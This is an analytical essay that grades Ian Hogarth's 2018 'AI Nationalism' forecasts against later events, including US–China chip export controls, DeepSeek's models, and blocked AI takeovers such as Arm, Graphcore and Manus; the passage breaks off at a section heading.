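# Ian Hogarth's 2018 "AI Nationalism" essay: how its forecast of a US–China AI arms race has held up

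## What the essay predicted, and how to grade it

On 13 June 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published *AI Nationalism*, an essay about how machine learning would change relations between states. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hogarth expected rapid progress in it to create "a new kind of geopolitics", which he called AI nationalism. He expected governments to treat AI as a source of national power and protect their own AI industries, with the United States and China well ahead of other countries.

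Hogarth had studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and had co-founded and run Songkick, a concert service with 17 million monthly users. By 2018 he had invested in more than 30 start-ups, mainly in applied machine learning. These details come from *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), the first edition of a yearly survey he wrote with another investor, Nathan Benaich. They also declared interests in companies they discussed, including Alphabet, Nvidia and Baidu.

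Hogarth gave the essay as a talk for nine months before publishing it. The week it came out, the investor Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth thanked for comments, wrote in *Matt's Thoughts In Between* of "the next big idea in geopolitics" and disagreed only about whether a Labour government in Britain might nationalise an AI company. Five years later the British government put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce, so the forecast has had influential readers. But nobody can grade it as it stands, because it gives no probabilities and almost no dates.

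### From machine learning to an arms race

Hogarth began with three ways machine learning could unsettle states. Commercial uses would build vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested best might end up the richest. New weapons and cyberattacks might give military supremacy to whoever invested earliest. More general AI would speed up science. He thought this might be the most profound of the three changes, and gave the example of a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor.

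Hogarth argued that governments could not ignore stakes of that size, any more than they had ignored oil or nuclear technology. They would start from very unequal positions. Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu took most of the commercial gains from machine learning, and all seven were based in the United States or China. Countries without such companies, which Hogarth called domestic champions, would lose jobs to automation while the profits, and most of the tax on them, went abroad. He repeated the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee's concern that these countries would become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their software.

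Britain was his main example. Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for £400 million in 2014. Hogarth asked whether the British government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should now buy the company back.

The last step creates a feedback loop. If states poured money into AI to keep up with each other, progress would probably speed up, which would raise the stakes again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might also arrive sooner.

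Hogarth used "arms race" mainly as a metaphor for a competition in which the value each side creates is "partly a function of their relative strength over a competitor". He also used it literally, to a lesser extent, for autonomous weapons and cyberattack. The metaphorical definition is loose enough to fit ordinary business rivalry, so a test of his forecast must also require that the competitors are governments and that they act to improve their position against each other.

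He then listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade:

1. fund research and universities;
2. shape standards and regulation to suit domestic needs and companies;
3. subsidise venture capital;
4. invest directly in key companies;
5. become a major customer of domestic champions;
6. block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies;
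7. block foreign investment in them;
8. block their partnerships with foreign companies;
9. nationalise them.

Hogarth expected governments to use the measures near the end of this list much more often "over the next few years", which is the closest the essay comes to giving a deadline.

Hogarth also acknowledged evidence against his forecast. Talent and capital cross borders, and between 2016 and 2017 American-backed deals in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 to 20, while Chinese-backed deals in American ones rose from 19 to 31. The South African group Naspers owned a third of Tencent. These figures could have supported a forecast of growing interdependence. Most of the essay depends on Hogarth's judgement that the economic and military shock of AI would be strong enough to override it.

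### Nine claims and their tests

The essay contains at least nine separate claims. Each needs a test that it could fail.

| Claim | What would bear it out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. US–China rivalry over AI intensifies | Both governments take new steps aimed at the other's position in AI | The steps stem from other quarrels; AI trade and investment open up again |
| 2. Chips are China's weak link, and Taiwan and Korea become more fraught | Lack of foreign chips holds back Chinese AI; the powers contend for access to Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers | China makes leading AI chips in quantity; tension has no link to chips |
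| 3. States block takeovers, investments and partnerships, or nationalise | Several governments stop deals because of AI; for full marks, one nationalises an AI company | Governments have the powers and let the deals through |
| 4. State spending on AI grows enormously | Public spending reaches at least ten times its 2018 level | Public spending merely doubles or triples |
| 5. No US antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Washington brings no case, and China is a reason | One federal lawsuit against either company |
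| 6. Leading labs stop publishing some key research | Labs withhold work and give misuse as the reason | Labs go on publishing, or withhold work only to protect profits |
| 7. AI becomes the most important area of government policy | Leaders, budgets and voters rank AI above defence, health and the economy | Any of these still ranks higher |
| 8. The race speeds up AI | Progress that would have come later without state rivalry | Commercial competition explains the pace; rivalry slows one side down |
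| 9. Cooperation follows | States create a body that runs AI as a shared good | Lasting rivalry, though no date makes this final |

The claims differ widely in how easily they could be proved wrong. The fifth is the boldest in form, because a single court filing would refute it, although Hogarth softened it with "for now". The seventh, that AI policy "will become the single most important area of government policy", sets a very high bar because it requires AI policy to outrank every other area. The eighth is about cause and effect, so fast progress alone would not confirm it, and Hogarth hedged it with "potentially".

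Some of the essay's wording is weaker than it first appears. On takeovers, it forecasts only that politicians "will start to question" whether to block or reverse them. On money, Hogarth wrote that public and private investment in AI research and commercialisation "could be 10-100X what it is today" *if* states moved as the United States had done with the Manhattan Project. His unconditional claim was that government spending at the time was "tiny" beside what was to come. The table tests this claim by using a tenfold increase as the threshold. Hogarth put unclassified US government spending on AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016, so the American threshold would be about $12 billion a year.

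The ninth claim is closer to a hope. Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good under something like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations, and thought a period of nationalism would probably come first. He gave no date, so the claim could come true at any time and can hardly be proved wrong.

### What had already happened by June 2018

A forecaster deserves no credit for events that readers could already see, and Hogarth's essay lists such events in a timeline. It starts in 2014 with China's "Big Fund" for semiconductors, worth 138 billion yuan. It also includes Germany's failure to stop the Chinese purchase of the robot maker Kuka in 2016, and the growing use of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, to block Chinese deals.

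China had also made its ambition public. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, best known for its goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the plan available in English by 1 August. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Competition between the two countries was therefore already under way when Hogarth wrote, so only its intensification can count in favor of his forecast.

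Hogarth cited President Trump's decision in March 2018 to block Broadcom's takeover of Qualcomm, the American chip designer, as a sign of US–China tension over chips. The case fits that description less neatly than the essay suggests. The White House's *Presidential Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* shows that Broadcom was then organised under the laws of Singapore. The US Treasury still feared that Broadcom would cut long-term investment in 5G mobile networks and leave an opening for Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector*. The case is therefore evidence of technological protectionism before the essay, but the stated worry was about mobile networks rather than AI.

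Hogarth listed France's rule under January 2018, but that was when the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that foreign buyers of AI companies would need state approval (Agence Europe's *France extends its controls on foreign investments in strategic sectors to digital* (2018) gives the day as 15 January). The decree appeared on 1 December 2018 and took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the French Ministry of Economy and Finance's *La France renforce son dispositif de contrôle des investissements étrangers* (2019). It covered research and development in AI, along with robotics, semiconductors and several other fields. The rule was still only a minister's promise in June 2018, so Hogarth can take a little credit for France's later adopting it.

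His timeline omits the US Commerce Department's April 2018 decision to ban the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American technology for seven years. The department said ZTE had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea, as Fortune's *The U.S. Has Banned Chinese Telecoms Firm ZTE From Buying American Tech* (2018) reported. Again AI was not the reason, but the ban showed two months before the essay that Washington could cut a large Chinese company off from its suppliers. He therefore deserves less credit for predicting that chips would become a pressure point.

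The baseline reduces the credit for the first three claims the most. It also somewhat reduces the credit for the sixth, because Hogarth supported that claim with a line from the recent charter of the AI laboratory OpenAI, whose staff already expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. The claims about antitrust and the supremacy of AI policy depended much less on events already under way.

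### How a grade goes wrong

Prior trends can inflate the grades, and so can vague terms such as "arms race", "key research" and "leading", which a grader can stretch after the event to cover whatever happened. A reader may also remember the claims that came true and forget the rest, which is easy when one of the essay's nine ideas is more famous than the others. The claims also overlap, so a single American ban on chip sales to China could count three times, under the first, second and third claims.

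The missing deadlines are the biggest obstacle to grading the essay. *State of AI*, which Benaich and Hogarth published on 29 June 2018, sixteen days after the essay, provides a useful comparison. It ends with eight predictions for the next twelve months, several of which restate ideas from the essay with a deadline and a threshold. The grades below come from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a page that also covers every later edition.

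| Prediction for June 2018 to June 2019 | Published grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A lab in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese labs win the ActivityNet contest and train an image model in four minutes |
| DeepMind succeeds at the video game StarCraft | Hit | AlphaStar beats a top player 5–0 |
| Deep learning stays dominant | Partial | Yes, but hard to evaluate |
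| A drug found by machine learning does well in trials | Miss | Did not happen |
| US and Chinese companies buy over $5 billion of European machine-learning companies | Miss | Did not happen |
| An OECD government blocks a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | Did not happen |
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | Did not happen |
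| A major research institution "goes dark" because of geopolitical concerns | Hit | MIRI's new policy and OpenAI's GPT-2 |

A partial counts as half a hit, so the score is (3 + 0.5) / 8, or 44%. Without the half credit, it is 3 out of 8, or 38%. Five of the eight predictions concern the geography and politics of AI, and of those, two were graded as hits and three as misses. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 44% is the lowest score of any year from 2018 to 2025, compared with 57% for all 69 graded predictions. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

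The predictions graded as correct also deserve suspicion. The ActivityNet result came from a computer-vision conference that ended on 22 June 2018, a week before Benaich and Hogarth published the prediction, so the grade depends entirely on the four-minute training run.

The "goes dark" hit has a bigger problem, because the prediction named rivalry between states as the motive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay internal by default. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that staff would make faster progress without having to write up half-formed ideas, that they thought more freely in private, and that some insights might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it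 safe. He did not give rivalry between states as a reason. It is also not obvious that this was "key work", since Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text. It published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the dangers: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. Its closest reference to geopolitics was a remark that some of the people already spreading disinformation online were political actors. The secrecy was also temporary, and OpenAI later released the largest version as the last stage of a planned sequence (*GPT-2 1.5B release*).

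The prediction, as worded, therefore got the motive wrong. The State of AI Report defines a partial as a forecast that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, and this one fits that definition well. Regrading it as a partial brings the total to 3 out of 8, or 38%. A strict marker who graded it as a miss would get 31%.

The essay's version of the forecast is fairly good, and better than the doubtful version that gave a different motive. The two are sixteen days apart. In the essay, Hogarth wrote that labs would stop sharing some research "to avoid enabling malicious actors", which is close to the reason OpenAI gave eight months later. OpenAI's staff even quoted the same sentence of their charter that Hogarth had quoted.

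The published grade for the chip prediction is a miss, though a generous grader could give it partial credit. In May 2019 the United States barred its companies from supplying Huawei with many goods. In early June, with less than four weeks of the forecast year left, Chinese officials summoned foreign technology companies, including South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. The New York Times reported that officials warned of dire consequences for companies that complied with the American ban. *China calls in foreign tech firms after Huawei sales ban*, a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star, cites people briefed on two of the meetings who described a softer tone. Grading the prediction a miss is defensible because the talks were private and no Taiwanese company appears among those named.

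Less than eleven months after the deadline, the same prediction looked right. On 15 May 2020, the US Commerce Department extended its rules to chips made for Huawei outside the United States with American software or technology. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) singled out the likely effect on foreign factories that made chips for Huawei and its design arm, HiSilicon. The most important of those was TSMC, in Taiwan. By the time the United States imposed much broader export controls in 2022, the prediction had clearly come true, though after its deadline.

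The State of AI Report describes its misses in general as errors of "timing, more than direction". That is fair for chips, but the same excuse fits almost any failed forecast, since one with no deadline could still come true. For the essay, "the next few years" can reasonably run to June 2023, five years after publication. Later events, up to December 2026, can still show that Hogarth had the direction right, but they should earn him less credit, because every extra year gives other causes, such as a pandemic, a war or a change of president, more time to produce the same result.

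## Chips, national plans and DeepSeek: the US–China contest since 2018

By June 2023, the end of Hogarth's five-year forecast period, the United States had moved from punishing individual Chinese companies to limiting what China as a whole could buy, and it was citing AI as a reason.

### From Huawei to all of China

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed foreign organisations without a licence. The department cited Huawei's alleged dealings with Iran, not AI. In May 2020 a further rule extended the restrictions to foreign factories that made chips for Huawei using American tools or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory used them, including those of Huawei's Taiwanese suppliers. The target was still one company, although its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, also designed Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

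On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to buyers anywhere in China. The bureau restated its reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It said it had given little notice because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

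This is the best evidence for Hogarth's first claim, that US–China rivalry over AI would intensify. Four years and four months after the essay, one government took a new step explicitly aimed at the other's position in AI.

The controls kept expanding for more than two years. The 2023 revision extended them to dozens more countries and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies operated. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the first controls on the trained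 parameters of some AI models.

### How the rules define a restricted chip

The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800.

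Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, a figure that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The rules use the figure without that shortcut, 989 trillion.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 |
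| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both had a processing-power score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing power the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was legal to export even though its score was more than three times the threshold.

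The 2023 revision dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then released the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 limit.

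A chip designer who knows the formula can keep a chip just below the limit and improve whatever the formula ignores, which in this case was memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters when a model is answering users because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

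### Relaxing and tightening since 2025

The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened export controls on chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge. In May, after protests from industry and allies, it said it would not enforce the worldwide licensing system. In July it said it would license the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

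The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January. Officials would now judge applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second case by case, instead of presuming refusal. These limits also fit particular products, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales, and an American laboratory had to test each batch. The H200s, made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

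Beijing then became the obstacle to H200 sales in China. In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent were receiving some under China's own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

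The day before Kress spoke, the US government had tightened its rules again. Chinese companies can use chips they do not own by renting time in data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million TPP of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

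The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed had arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but the company reinstated him on the 23rd, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

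The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The administration was divided at the time over how to regulate chip sales abroad, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), but the chip dispute remained unresolved. In early December Nvidia's licensed sales had stopped, and the two governments had until 10 January to extend their trade truce.

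### China's plans and China's replies

Much of what China did would probably have happened without any American controls. The 2017 plan aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025, on the way to its 2030 goal. It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry in 2030. The state chip fund began in 2014, before the American pressure. A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion, two and a half times the first. American pressure may explain some of that growth.

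The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, also looks like domestic economic policy. It is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and it aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, are more mixed. They repeat the AI Plus goals but also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies. Three years of export controls help explain that language.

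Beijing also has two motives for pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip. Beijing later restricted the H200 when American policy was at its most permissive and Chinese companies wanted more computing power. If Beijing had only wanted its AI companies to catch up quickly, it would have let the chips in, but it also wanted customers for Huawei.

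China's controls on minerals are much more clearly responses to US measures. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences from 1 August. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its memory and equipment controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs with controls on seven rare earths. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced far broader controls, including special review of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. It suspended them within weeks, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

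In August 2026 China tightened controls on drone exports and put six American organisations on its countermeasures list in response to US restrictions on Chinese companies, as China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reported. After the November data-centre rule, China's commerce ministry threatened further steps if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

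### DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download either model, and R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

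Investors were reacting partly to the estimated $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. That estimate assumes a rent of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of H800 time reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, the training would take about 57 days.

The $5.6 million figure may be a fair price for training the final model, but it doesn't include the cost of building a laboratory that could do so. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the later work on R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), estimated that the company's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion.

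Many people concluded that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the leading American laboratories with chips that were meant to be second-rate. The scarcity of chips may also have pushed its engineers to find efficiencies that richer rivals had neglected. DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia has since fallen too. In December 2026, it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

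But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 formula had allowed. Its success is good evidence that the 2022 rules were badly drawn, but weak evidence about the stricter rules that replaced them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company was held back by the embargo on advanced chips, not by a lack of money. Running a model on Huawei chips is also easier than training one on them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training.

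Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He has an interest in that conclusion, because he runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and supports the controls. His underlying point still seems right, because a laboratory with more chips can copy an efficient method and apply it on a larger scale.

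There is also a dispute over how much of the catching up was DeepSeek's own work. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that the method is common, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

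According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models would struggle to overtake the American models they learn from, and chip controls would not block one of the main ways China keeps up.

### A small gap in models, a large one in compute

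China's best models are some months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since 2023 at seven months in a January 2026 analysis. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. China's best models are also the strongest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) from any country.

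The gap in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The fourteenfold difference between these flagship sites suggests that export controls have had some effect, though it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total compute, and Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad.

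The two readings of DeepSeek are partly about different things. The controls failed to keep China from building models close to the frontier, but they do seem to have limited how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. By late 2026, though, some of the chip shortage was Beijing's choice, as the H200s in Hong Kong show.

### How the first two claims did

Claim 1, that the rivalry would intensify, counts as a hit. The United States escalated in October 2022, well within the five years. China had done less by June 2023. Its clearest step was the decision that May to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company. Its minerals controls came later. Both governments were already competing when Hogarth wrote, so he gets credit for predicting how much the rivalry would grow, not for noticing that it existed.

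Washington's policy reversals count against part of Hogarth's forecast. He expected an "accelerated arms race", but Washington restricted the H20 chip and released it within three months, later approved a much better chip, and then closed off data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster described the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022. The overall direction is clear enough, but anyone using the essay to predict policy in 2025 would often have been wrong.

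Claim 2 has also held up, and it was more specific. Hogarth called semiconductors "arguably the weakest link" in China's AI strategy and noted that China spent $260 billion a year importing them and related products, more than it spent on importing oil. Eight years later, chips are still what China lacks most. He was also right about Taiwan's factories, since the 2020 rule worked by controlling what they could make for Huawei. Korea has mattered less, though the 2024 memory controls affected Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan was a source of tension long before AI, and the chip fund already showed that China knew its chip industry was weak, so Hogarth was interpreting public evidence well more than making a daring forecast.

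Hogarth did not foresee the use of export controls. None of the nine policies on his list involves denying chips to a rival. The closest is blocking partnerships between domestic and foreign AI companies, and his timeline noted that in April 2018 Washington was considering emergency powers to do this. His list covers what a state does for its own AI companies, whereas export controls restrict a rival and have cost Nvidia, an American company, billions of dollars in sales. China's restrictions on imported chips are closer to the protectionism he had in mind.

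Hogarth's advice to smaller countries also assumed that a country could simply buy compute. He thought that Germany, Singapore, Britain and Canada could in theory compete "head to head" with the United States and China on compute, because even the largest companies' bills were small beside a government's budget. But since 19 November 2026, a Singaporean company has needed US government permission to buy Nvidia's best chips.

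## Takeovers, state money, antitrust and secrecy: what governments and companies did at home

The lower half of Hogarth's policy list runs from blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships to nationalising AI companies. He expected governments to do much more of this, and they did, though often for reasons other than AI.

### Blocked deals

The largest deal to fail within the five years was Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, the chip designer based in Cambridge. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm for $40 billion and gave up in February 2022. Hogarth can claim some foresight, because the 2020 edition of his yearly State of AI Report predicted that the sale would not go through, and the report lists that prediction as correct.

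The main obstacle to Nvidia's purchase of Arm was ordinary competition law. Arm licenses its designs to most of the chip industry, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal in December 2021 because Nvidia could have used Arm to hold back competitors. British ministers also cited national security when they ordered a fuller investigation. But Arm already belonged to a Japanese company, SoftBank, which Britain had allowed to buy it in 2016.

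Britain acquired the powers Hogarth wanted. The National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022 and lets ministers block or undo deals on security grounds. Buyers must notify the government of large purchases in 17 sectors, including AI. Ministers first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, citing its possible military use. This blocked partnership, in a field close to AI, fits the forecast well. Later that year they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, to sell most of a chip factory in Newport, but that factory did not make AI chips.

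The Act has done less to protect the companies Hogarth named. He listed several British firms that were still independent, including the AI chip designer Graphcore and the cybersecurity company Darktrace, and asked what the government would do if a foreign giant made an offer. His answer was "At present, nothing." In 2024 the government had new powers under the Act, but it let SoftBank buy Graphcore and Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, buy Darktrace for $5.3 billion.

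DeepMind, Hogarth's main test case, went the opposite way from what he wanted. Google still owns it, and no British government is known to have tried to buy it back. The Act cannot be used to undo the sale, since it covers only deals completed after 11 November 2020. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory builds Google's Gemini models. By the end of the five years, DeepMind was less independent than when Hogarth wrote. Google's money may well have been worth the loss of independence, since Hogarth himself thought DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to do the same work alone.

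The US Congress widened the powers of CFIUS in August 2018 to cover some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology. Hogarth deserves little credit for predicting this, because the bill was already well advanced when his essay came out in June. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a Saudi fund sell its shares in Rain AI, an American start-up designing AI chips.

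Washington also did something his list omits, which was to stop Americans from investing in a rival's AI companies. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023 and they took effect in January 2025. They forbid investment in Chinese AI systems meant for military use or mass surveillance, and in any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10²³. A common rule of thumb gives the amount for a language model:

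training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On that test alone, an American fund could have invested in the model that alarmed Wall Street, as long as it notified the Treasury.

The clearest case of AI nationalism came from China. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, began in Beijing. After the American fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move let it get around American restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). By the end of 2025 it was earning $100 million a year, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

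In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with its rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported that from March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the takeover in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again.

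The agency acted under a security review of foreign investment, not competition law. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* adds that Beijing said in April it would look much harder at foreign investment in its AI companies, particularly from the United States. Hogarth had suggested, with Britain and DeepMind in mind, that governments might come to question whether to reverse an AI takeover after the fact. Almost eight years later, China has reversed one.

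### Control without nationalisation

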